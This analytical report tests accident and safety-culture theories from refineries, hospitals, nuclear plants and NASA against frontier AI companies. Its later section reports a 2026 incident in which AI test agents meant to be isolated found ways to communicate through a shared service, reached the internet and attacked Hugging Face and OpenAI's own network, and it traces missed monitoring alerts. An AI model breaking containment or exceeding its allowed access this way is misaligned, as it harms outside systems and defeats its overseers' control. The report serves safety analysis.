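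Roberts adds that the researchers knew little about the history of the organizations they studied, so they probably failed to recognize procedures that no longer served any purpose. She tells an apocryphal story about an American artillery drill just before the Second World War, in which one soldier always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the soldier's job had been to hold the horses. A company that copies everything a reliable organization does may copy obsolete procedures too.

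Hopkins objected in 2007 that researchers had never agreed on what a high-reliability organization is. Roberts replies that Gene Rochlin had already published six criteria in 1993. Among other things, the organization must perform well, and must stay safe to be allowed to keep operating. It can't easily trade safety for capacity, and it avoids learning its main tasks by trial and error because it might not get another trial after the first error.

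Most of these criteria describe the demands on an organization, not its accident record. Researchers could therefore use them to list every organization that faces the same demands, including those that had disasters, and look for differences between them. NASA's shuttle program, which lost two crews, would arguably belong on that list.

Dulac and colleagues (journal version, Leveson 2009) argue that the Berkeley cases don't contradict Perrow because the systems were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handoffs, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte and Consolini's 1991 article, which reports that these organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of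 operations". By contrast, the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components of the two most critical kinds, and over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved.

This objection is strong for carriers and air traffic control because it relies on how they work, not just on their safety records. But Dulac and colleagues' list of the Berkeley cases omits the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which Roberts includes. The objection doesn't apply to that case, because Perrow clearly classed nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled. Diablo Canyon is still weak evidence that its habits prevent accidents, since dozens of other American plants have also avoided a meltdown, whether or not they had the same habits.

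Dulac and colleagues also argue that carrier crews can easily put safety first in peacetime, because getting aircraft on and off the deck safely is most of their job. In war, speed and the wider mission compete with safety. They admit that they found no statistics comparing peacetime with wartime, and offer the grounding of the carrier Enterprise and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the Vincennes as signs of combat stress. The Enterprise example doesn't fit, because the ship's two well-known groundings in the 1980s happened in San Francisco Bay and during exercises off California, not in combat. Both were navigation failures, so they do show that a carrier with safe flight operations can still run aground.

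La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in these organizations feared "being lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency". In a 1994 reply, La Porte complained that Sagan had made a straw man of the group's work, which described how some organizations operated and did not promise that they would stay safe. This defense of the researchers is reasonable, but it doesn't help Hendrycks and colleagues, who rely partly on the 1991 article.

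### Hospitals that adopted the practices

Hospitals provide better evidence on whether an organization can become safer by copying the practices. In 2019 the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, a research service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reviewed what had happened at hospitals that tried. It found seven studies of results, mostly from children's hospitals. Four described broad programs and counted serious safety events, meaning serious harm to a patient after staff departed from best practice or the standard of care:

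| Hospital system | Fall in serious safety events | Time since the program began |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio children's hospitals (a group of eight) | 55% | 2 years |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 83% | 2 years |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 67% | 4 years |
| Genesis Health System | 100% | 9 years |

A fifth system, Johns Hopkins, reported 79% fewer potentially preventable harms after a similar program. The practices included training staff to prevent errors, teaching colleagues to coach one another, holding short safety meetings and investigating the causes of mistakes more thoroughly.

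However, none of the seven studies had a control group over the same period. Many hospitals were installing electronic medical records at the time, which can prevent errors on their own, and treatment of some diseases was improving. Many of the studies also reported that the hospitals were already performing well at the start. The review rates the overall strength of the evidence as low.

The four results in the table are less independent than they look. All four systems hired the same consulting firm. Nationwide and Cincinnati are Ohio children's hospitals, so their results may overlap with those of the Ohio group. The review suggests that hospitals improved more the longer they continued, but one of the two-year results is better than the four-year result.

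The percentages can also come from small counts. Cincinnati started with 0.9 events per 10,000 adjusted patient days, a measure of how much care a hospital provides. A hospital with 100,000 such days a year would expect about nine events. Even if its underlying rate stayed the same, it would have four or fewer in about one year in eighteen. Luck probably doesn't explain all the results together, but it might account for part of any one of them, especially if a hospital began its program after an unusually bad year.

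The survey results from Cincinnati don't fit the theory well. Serious events fell by two thirds, but staff answers about openness of communication got worse, and answers about whether the hospital punished people for errors didn't change. Perhaps staff rated openness lower because they had learned to expect more of it. Or the program may have worked through better procedures and more money rather than the attitudes that the five principles emphasize. At Nationwide, the staff working on quality improvement grew from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. A hospital that spent the same money on some other safety program might have done as well.

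The review accepts that randomized trials are impractical for an effort that changes a whole hospital. It recommends starting at some sites while others wait, then comparing the two groups. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a chance to do this in 2019, when it chose 18 hospitals to go first. But it picked them partly for their better safety performance, so a simple comparison with the hospitals that waited would be misleading.

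Later publications haven't settled the question. *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2022), a journal version of the review, again associates the programs with better outcomes and rates the level of evidence as low. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), which covers a three-year pilot at a veterans' hospital in Missouri, opens by stating that there is no consensus on how to adopt the principles or on their direct effect.

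The hospital studies give managers some reason to try the practices, but are weaker evidence that the practices prevent catastrophes. Medical errors usually hurt one patient at a time and happen often enough for staff to learn from them. A program that reduces such errors might do nothing to prevent an accident that kills hundreds.

### "Safety culture prevents accidents"

The best direct evidence on safety culture comes from American nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) uses a summer 2010 survey of staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. Researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site and got usable answers from 2,876, about 46 per site. Staff rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point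 scale.

Morrow and her co-authors then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and in 2011. Some of the correlations are below. A negative number means sites with better culture scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
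| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings with causes linked to culture | −0.39 | −0.20* |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Worker accidents | 0.01* | −0.25* |

Across 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so culture scores and plant performance seem to be correlated.

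The link is moderate. Where it was significant, culture scores accounted for 7% to 21% of the differences between sites. If both measures followed a bell curve, guessing that a site with a below-average culture score had an above-average number of emergency shutdowns would be right about 62% of the time for 2010 and 59% for 2011, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A regulator could reasonably use culture scores to decide which plants to examine first, but not to certify a plant as safe.

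The study also can't show that culture caused the better performance, as Morrow and colleagues say. The survey ran from June to August 2010, but the performance figures covered the whole year, so some shutdowns happened before the survey and may have led staff to rate their plant's culture lower. The 2011 figures are better on this point, but old equipment could make staff unhappy and cause frequent shutdowns in both years. Some of the outcomes also aren't fully independent of culture, because inspectors decide whether a fault reflects a wider habit at the plant.

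Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find links of similar size in other industries. Most of this research measures safety climate, meaning what staff say in surveys about how much their employer values safety. Morrow and colleagues report these average correlations, as strengths without the minus sign:

- 0.39 between an organization's safety climate and its safety outcomes, across six studies (Christian and colleagues, 2009);
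- 0.24 between safety climate and injury rates, across 11 studies (Beus and colleagues, 2010);
- 0.22 between safety climate and involvement in accidents across 25 studies that looked backward, and 0.35 across six that followed people forward (Clarke, 2006).

Clarke's result gives defenders some support, because the link was stronger in the studies that measured climate first. But there were only six of these, and individual studies that followed workplaces over time have had mixed results. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, safety climate predicted workers' motivation to work safely, which in turn influenced their behavior. Behavior predicted the next year's accidents, but climate itself did not.

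Neal and Griffin explain that safety climate affects accidents only indirectly. That could well be true, since effects shrink as they pass through several steps. If behavior had a correlation of 0.4 with both climate and accidents, the link between climate and accidents through behavior would be only about 0.16. Researchers could easily miss an effect of that size in a small sample. If so, a campaign to improve attitudes probably wouldn't reduce accidents much.

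Most of these studies count injuries, which are a poor guide to disasters. Most workplace injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, which a refinery can prevent with handrails and gloves while its pressure valves corrode. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistakenly read its improving injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

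The nuclear study supports keeping the two apart. Worker accidents were the only one of the 11 measures with no significant link to the overall culture score in either year. Emergency shutdowns are closer to what the public fears from a reactor, but they are much less serious than a meltdown and usually mean that a safety system worked. The researchers had no meltdowns to analyze, so they couldn't test whether culture prevents them.

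Investigators who find a weak safety culture after a disaster already know that the disaster happened. They rarely visit similar organizations that had no disaster, where they might also find a weak culture. Defenders often cite these repeated findings in reply, and Morrow and colleagues include Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima among their examples.

Surveys can also fail to detect differences that matter. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that when Brookhaven National Laboratory researchers tried a special safety culture scale at a nuclear plant, it didn't distinguish between groups of staff whom they expected to differ. In the 2010 survey, nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility. Such questions averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little connection with how well the plants performed. No established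 score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, so an AI company that reports a good survey result under the European Code hasn't passed any known threshold.

In *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) searched research from 2001 to 2025 for attempts to improve safety culture, on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. They sorted the interventions by ten traits of a good safety culture and found none for two of them, a questioning attitude and decision-making. In the nuclear study, these two traits had significant links with performance most often.

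The most striking success for safety culture is a program that a federal regulator sponsored at an American railroad. Workers gave one another feedback on unsafe behavior, managers had leadership training, and the company analyzed and fixed problems. Derailments and other incidents fell by 81%. Since the railroad did all three at once, the result doesn't show whether better attitudes or the fixes caused the drop.

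Beckel and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis of 70 countries, in which airlines had better safety records where regulation and enforcement were stricter. The countries with stricter regulation also had better aviation infrastructure, so regulation may not be the whole explanation. The analysis is still some support for outside oversight, which doesn't require measuring attitudes.

### "Deviance is normalized in every industry"

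Vaughan documented the normalization of deviance in detail at NASA. The argument for outside oversight assumes that such drift is common, which evidence from one organization can't establish. The broadest source is *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), which covers 33 papers on healthcare, oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, railroads, firefighting and other hazardous work. The same themes appeared in most of these industries, including pressure to produce, growing comfort with risk and a lack of bad consequences.

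The review's method can't show that deviance becomes normal everywhere. The researchers searched databases for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and dropped papers that didn't discuss the idea. The search would probably miss a study of a hospital where staff kept following the rules, because such a study would be unlikely to use the phrase. Counting the industries in the review therefore shows where writers have applied the concept, but not how many organizations drift.

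Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data such as accident reports, and many presented no new findings. Only one person coded the texts. They call their diagram of how the process might work preliminary and untested. The themes also vary between industries. Growing comfort with risk, which is central to the diagram, appears in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but only three of the 14 on healthcare.

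There is some direct evidence of drift. In one study, researchers interviewed 28 people in aviation, including experienced pilots who had become used to flying in bad weather. In another, researchers observed Australian train drivers, conducted interviews, and found that the way drivers read signals had shifted over time to keep trains moving faster. These studies show that people in quite different jobs drift, but they were not designed to measure how common it is.

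The review also describes an analysis by Dillon and colleagues of how many anomalies NASA recorded on shuttle missions. The count tended to fall in the years before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and Dillon and colleagues think this was mainly because staff stopped treating familiar problems as anomalies. The count could also have fallen because engineers were fixing problems, but some problems clearly persisted. Insulating foam had broken off on at least 30 flights before the Columbia disaster, and NASA moved foam loss to a less serious category a few months before it.

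To know how dangerous drift is, researchers would also have to study organizations that drift without having a disaster. Suppose that ten of 10,000 plants have a disaster, and that staff at nine of those ten had been ignoring a safety rule. Case studies of the disasters would provide only that nine-out-of-ten figure, but the risk also depends on how common the behavior was at the other plants. If staff at half of them were ignoring a similar rule, plants where this happened would be about nine times as likely to have a disaster as the rest, whereas if staff at 90% of them were, ignoring the rule would make no difference to the risk.

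Some departures from procedure are improvements. Staff may drop a check because it never caught anything, and an investigator will call this normalization of deviance only if something later goes wrong. To avoid this hindsight bias, researchers could visit a random sample of organizations, compare the written rules with what people do, and return a few years later. Sedlar and colleagues suggest experiments in which workers respond to invented scenarios. These would be cheaper and could at least test what makes people accept more risk.

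Sedlar and colleagues reviewed how researchers use the concept of drift and didn't set out to measure how common drift is. A defender of outside oversight could say that the case for it doesn't require such a figure. If drift happens in some organizations and the people inside have trouble noticing it, a periodic check may be worthwhile wherever an accident would be very bad. That is a good argument for precaution, but it doesn't support a claim that any particular AI company is drifting.

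### Wording that the evidence allows

For each claim, the last column gives the strongest version that an author could state as fact on this evidence.

| Borrowed claim | Best evidence | Strongest defensible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems | Wolf's refinery studies; Sagan's near misses | Small faults in such systems can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and safeguards can't reduce the risk to zero. The theory does not say how often accidents will happen. |
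| High-reliability organizations avoid catastrophe | The Berkeley fieldwork; the VA Evidence Synthesis Program's review of hospitals | Some organizations have run hazardous technologies for long periods with few serious accidents. Several hospitals reported far fewer serious safety events after adopting similar practices, but without control groups. |
| Safety culture prevents accidents | Morrow and colleagues; meta-analyses of safety climate | Workplaces where staff rate safety culture more highly tend to have somewhat fewer injuries or operating problems. These studies don't show whether a better culture prevents rare disasters. |
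| Deviance is normalized in every industry | Sedlar and colleagues; Vaughan's study of NASA | Researchers have described the normalization of deviance in many hazardous industries. Their studies don't show how common it is or how often it leads to disaster. |

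## Whether the theories fit companies that train frontier AI

Even the cautiously worded claims come from studies of refineries, hospitals, nuclear plants and NASA. A company that trains frontier AI shares some features with these organizations, such as complicated equipment that runs day and night with staff on call. But, as Arnold pointed out, much of its work is building things that don't exist yet.

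### What counts as the system

Perrow's chart classes research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, and he did not expect normal accidents in such systems. AI companies would seem to fit that category, but the American magazine Reason points out that the chart included no software. It argues that Perrow's criteria put AI next to nuclear plants and space missions. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow later listed software failures among the newer risks.

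Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, took a third position. They rated the AI of the time as complex because nobody could trace how a model reached its output. But they rated it as loosely coupled because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten as algorithms began to interact directly, and thought this would make a normal accident only a matter of time. They recommended better regulation and looser coupling, such as a confirmation screen between a language model and a car's controls. They stated Perrow's theory as fact and didn't mention that specialists dispute it.

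These placements conflict partly because they are about different things. "AI" could mean at least four systems:

| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering one person | Complex: nobody can fully explain its answers | Loose: the person can ignore an answer or ask again |
| A training run | Complex: rewards shape behavior in ways that staff may notice late | Fairly loose: staff can pause the run, at a cost |
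| Many agents on shared computers | Complex: agents can affect one another through equipment that nobody meant as a link | Tight: agents act quickly, and one agent's discovery can spread to the rest |
| The whole company | Complex: teams depend on one another's work | Loose: managers can delay a release or reverse a decision |

These ratings are judgments, as Perrow's were. By these ratings, only the agents belong in the box where he expected normal accidents, and developers largely choose how tightly coupled the agents are. A developer can give agents separate computers, run fewer at once, or make them wait for approval before certain steps. These changes slow the work, but they are much easier than rebuilding a reactor.

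The theory is also harder to test when the system can be defined in several ways. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* observes that an analyst can define a system so that a given event either was or wasn't a normal accident. Kroll and his co-authors define an "AI system" very broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC*, including data, computers, review procedures, staff incentives and even political and economic forces. They have a good reason, since an accident can happen when every component works as specified. But with a definition that broad, almost any accident will involve an interaction that somebody failed to foresee.

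### What the reliable organizations had

La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, were puzzled by three organizations that had to meet a failure-free standard and mostly did. Those organizations had several advantages besides their habits:

| Condition | The Berkeley organizations | A frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the technology | Nearly full technical knowledge | Developers can't explain much of what their models do |
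| Experience | Long practice at the same tasks | A short history, and frequent new models |
| Mission | Settled: land aircraft, separate traffic, supply power | Mixed: invent more capable systems, sell them and keep them safe |
| Outside scrutiny | Military command or federal regulators | Some reporting laws, and mostly voluntary reviews |

AI companies do not fully meet any of the four conditions. Experience may matter less than it seems. Barkett and colleagues call the AI laboratories "adolescent institutions", but they also note that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it went wrong. Governments could change scrutiny sooner than the other three conditions.

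The mismatch in how people learn is more serious. Rochlin's criteria exclude organizations that learn their main tasks by trial and error, and training a model is largely trial and error, in which staff train it, find out what it does, and adjust. So a frontier developer as a whole is not the kind of organization the Berkeley group studied. High-reliability practices are more likely to work in teams that keep a service running or answer security alerts, where feedback comes sooner.

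NASA is a better precedent for the whole company. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organizations that it thought managed high risk well: two Navy submarine programs and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets before Air Force launches. The board concluded that NASA lacked the qualities of a high-reliability organization. Boin and Schulman (2008) replied in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* that the board had misapplied the research, because NASA's human spaceflight program had never been such an organization and could not be one. They proposed judging it as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

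That standard suits an AI company better. An inspector would ask how staff look for hazards and what they do when a model surprises them, and would pay less attention to the time since the last accident. But a company can show effort more easily than results. The Aerospace Corporation may also be a more useful example than an aircraft carrier, since a check before launch resembles the decision to release a model.

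### Measuring culture in a research company

NASA's case also shows that one can at least try to measure safety culture among researchers and engineers. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reported survey results for each center and included tests for biased responses. The consultants also interviewed staff and, according to ISHN's *NASA's safety culture*, used a "specially modified version" of their usual survey. The changes probably made the survey fit NASA better, but they made the scores harder to compare with those of other employers. In a volume that NASA (2006) published, La Porte called organizational culture a "slippery concept", though he still found it useful.

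Some survey questions written for plant operators would work at an AI company. Staff can say whether they feel free to raise a concern or believe they could stop an experiment. Other questions wouldn't mean much there. The nuclear survey asked whether safety takes priority over production goals, but a researcher's "production" might be a safety experiment. A question about following procedures is little help when an experiment is new and has no procedure.

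Such a survey would also be hard to check against accidents. The nuclear researchers compared 63 sites. With only the six large developers discussed earlier, a correlation between culture scores and safety would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the strongest one reported above for nuclear plants was 0.45. Comparing 60 teams inside one company would lower the threshold to about 0.25, but it would require an outcome that varies between teams, such as how quickly each one reports an unexpected result, and researchers would still learn little about disasters.

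### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far for testing the theories. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate through a shared internal service and to reach the internet. They then entered outside systems to look for answers to their tests. They also got into part of OpenAI's research network.

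The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports outside investigators' findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI found that many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had misunderstood how the test was scored.

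There were several chances to stop earlier. This table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date | Warning | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
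| July 4–5 | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team made repairs and testing resumed, but the agents had found new routes by July 8 |
| July 19 | Another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the break-in the next day |

#### As a normal accident

Someone who accepted Perrow's theory could have warned that a shared service might link agents meant to be separate, because shared connections of this kind are on his list of what makes a system complex. They could not have used the theory to predict when this would happen or how bad it would be.

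The rest of the story looks more like an avoidable accident than one of Perrow's normal accidents. In his purest cases, nobody does anything seriously wrong and nobody can work out what is happening in time. OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks between the first signs and the break-in, and the company was not running its main monitoring of what models write while reasoning on these tests. The cause was also fairly easy to identify afterwards. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Agents with impossible tasks and no good way to give up kept looking for other approaches.

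OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the June 27 alert.

A deeper difference from Three Mile Island is that the faults there combined by chance, whereas the agents were looking for weaknesses and telling one another what they found. Safeguards that would rarely fail together by accident may do so quite often when agents are searching for a combination of weaknesses. This makes the problem more like defending a bank than running a reactor. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes researchers who think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

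The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's label as a statement of fact and uses it to argue for better emergency response instead of bans on kinds of experiment. It draws a comparison with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread out of control, infected about 10% of the internet, and led to the first computer emergency response team. Perrow did consider that society might accept normal accidents because redesign would cost more, although the commentary claims he did not. His "tolerate and improve" category is for such cases. The history is also less reassuring than the commentary's argument, because the team began with four part-time workers and the wider network took more than 15 years to build.

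#### As a failure of reliability or culture

The high-reliability research fits the warnings better. People who treated every odd event as evidence about the whole system would probably have connected the late May observations with the June alert and the July outage. But the research also recommends leaving decisions to people close to the work, and the on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 were close to it. A defender could answer, perhaps correctly, that they lacked the relevant expertise. But the principle can't be tested if its supporters identify the experts only after seeing who was right.

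The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. This is closer to structural secrecy, one of the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues take from Vaughan, than to normalization of deviance. Testing did go on after repeated problems, which resembles normalization of deviance, but these leaders had not grown used to the message board. Barkett and colleagues instead cite the incident in their discussion of false assurance. It shows that containment failed, but not that anyone had relied on past success.

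OpenAI's account includes no measure of safety culture from before the incident, so readers can only infer a weak culture from what went wrong. A simpler explanation needs no accident theory. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that models pursue a goal by any available means unless their training prevents it, and that competition gives companies little reason to add controls on their own. Dulac and colleagues' distinction between reliability and safety also applies here. The agents were very reliable in the sense that they kept working on their tasks for days, but this persistence was part of the danger.

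#### What could have counted against the theories

Suppose that July had passed quietly. Perrow's supporters could have said that the accident hadn't happened yet, and Vaughan's that the calm was breeding false confidence. Admirers of high reliability could have credited good habits. Since all of them could have explained either outcome, the incident is weak evidence for any of them. They would have needed to commit themselves to something more specific beforehand:

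| Theory | A prediction that could fail | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Companies whose agents share more equipment will have more unforeseen combinations of faults | Equal rates where agents are well separated |
| High reliability | Companies that investigate small anomalies will have fewer serious breaches | Equal rates whether or not they investigate |
| Safety culture | Teams with better survey scores will report problems sooner | No link between scores and reporting |
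| Normalization of deviance | Staff will have knowingly accepted more departures from the rules before a breach than at similar times without one | The same number before quiet periods |

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Three companies are too few for statistical analysis, but comparing how each responded to early warning signs would reveal more than studying OpenAI alone.

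Outsiders can't yet make that comparison, even for OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at the company and concentrates on the models. OpenAI limited the review to events from July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), which excluded the missed warnings of May and June that matter most to a theory of organizations. METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, has called for fuller inquiries (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

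### Whether nuclear lessons need a close match

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two things compared are quite different. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, and followed up their reference lists. She left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI. That left 43, which she sorted into four categories:

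1. the early development and control of transformative technologies;
2. international security and strategy;
3. international institutions and agreements;
4. domestic safety regulation.

The last category, which is the closest to this report's subject, is fairly new and rests on about seven works, including the risk framework by Campos and colleagues. Their main lesson is that developers should prevent harm through risk management and a strong safety culture. Some also propose a single outside regulator, liability rules modeled on nuclear law, or reporting of near misses. Hatz calls this category "quite optimistic" because the works suggest that AI rules can build on proven frameworks with some adaptation.

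Her method may explain part of that optimism, because the review would not include someone who studied nuclear regulation, decided that it had little to teach AI developers and recommended nothing. "Proven" also needs care, because a regulatory system can have a good record without anyone knowing which of its parts produced it.

Hatz cites several critics who think AI and nuclear weapons differ too much to compare. They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. AI also changes quickly, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without being close. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify nuclear policies that would fail for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

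She is right about those uses, and they cover some of the borrowing in this survey. A developer can use Perrow's idea of coupling to look for dangerous links between agents without believing that AI is like a reactor. But her reply doesn't support the claim that high-reliability practices will prevent AI catastrophes. That causal prediction does depend on AI developers being like high-reliability organizations in the ways that matter.

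Hidden software, which the critics raise, is a big problem for a treaty between rivals, but less of one for a national regulator that can demand access to a company's records. The speed of AI development and disagreement about the risks are problems for national regulators too. An AI inspector may finish reviewing one model after the company has moved on to the next, whereas a nuclear inspector can check a plant against a fairly stable design.

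### "Normal" in another sense

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" differently from Perrow. They mean that AI is a tool, like electricity or the internet, that will change society over decades and that people can keep under control. They argue that ordinary safety measures can do much to reduce its risks, whereas Perrow's sense of the word could suggest that they expect disasters.

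They give developers and the organizations that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases and want regulation to fill the gaps. When discussing accidents, they don't refer to Perrow or high-reliability organizations. They borrow practical tools from safety engineering, including fail-safes, automatic cutoffs and redundancy, but don't raise Sagan's objection that redundancy can backfire.

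They do use the idea of safety culture. They compare four self-driving car companies: Waymo, Uber's self-driving unit, Cruise and Tesla. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and the best safety results, while Uber's unit had a lax safety culture and Uber had to sell it. They believe safety helped cause commercial success. Cruise's loss of its license supports this view, since it directly held the company back. But four companies are a small sample, and people may have formed their views of each company's culture after seeing how the company did.

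Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons are. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power plants, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country with careless AI rules would mostly harm itself. They exclude military AI from this argument. They admit that a very powerful company could cause damage far beyond itself, and they treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a separate problem of misalignment.

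The July incident counts against one of their main assumptions, that risks come mostly from deploying AI rather than developing it. OpenAI was still testing these agents, and the harm fell partly on another company. They also expected agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period to be "more ineffective" than dangerous in open-ended settings. These agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into other companies' systems without improving their scores.

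Other parts of the case support their view. OpenAI had stronger protections on its public products but had not applied them to these tests. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That suggests fairly ordinary controls can greatly reduce the risk where companies use them. It doesn't support relying on market forces to make companies use them during development, when customers aren't watching.
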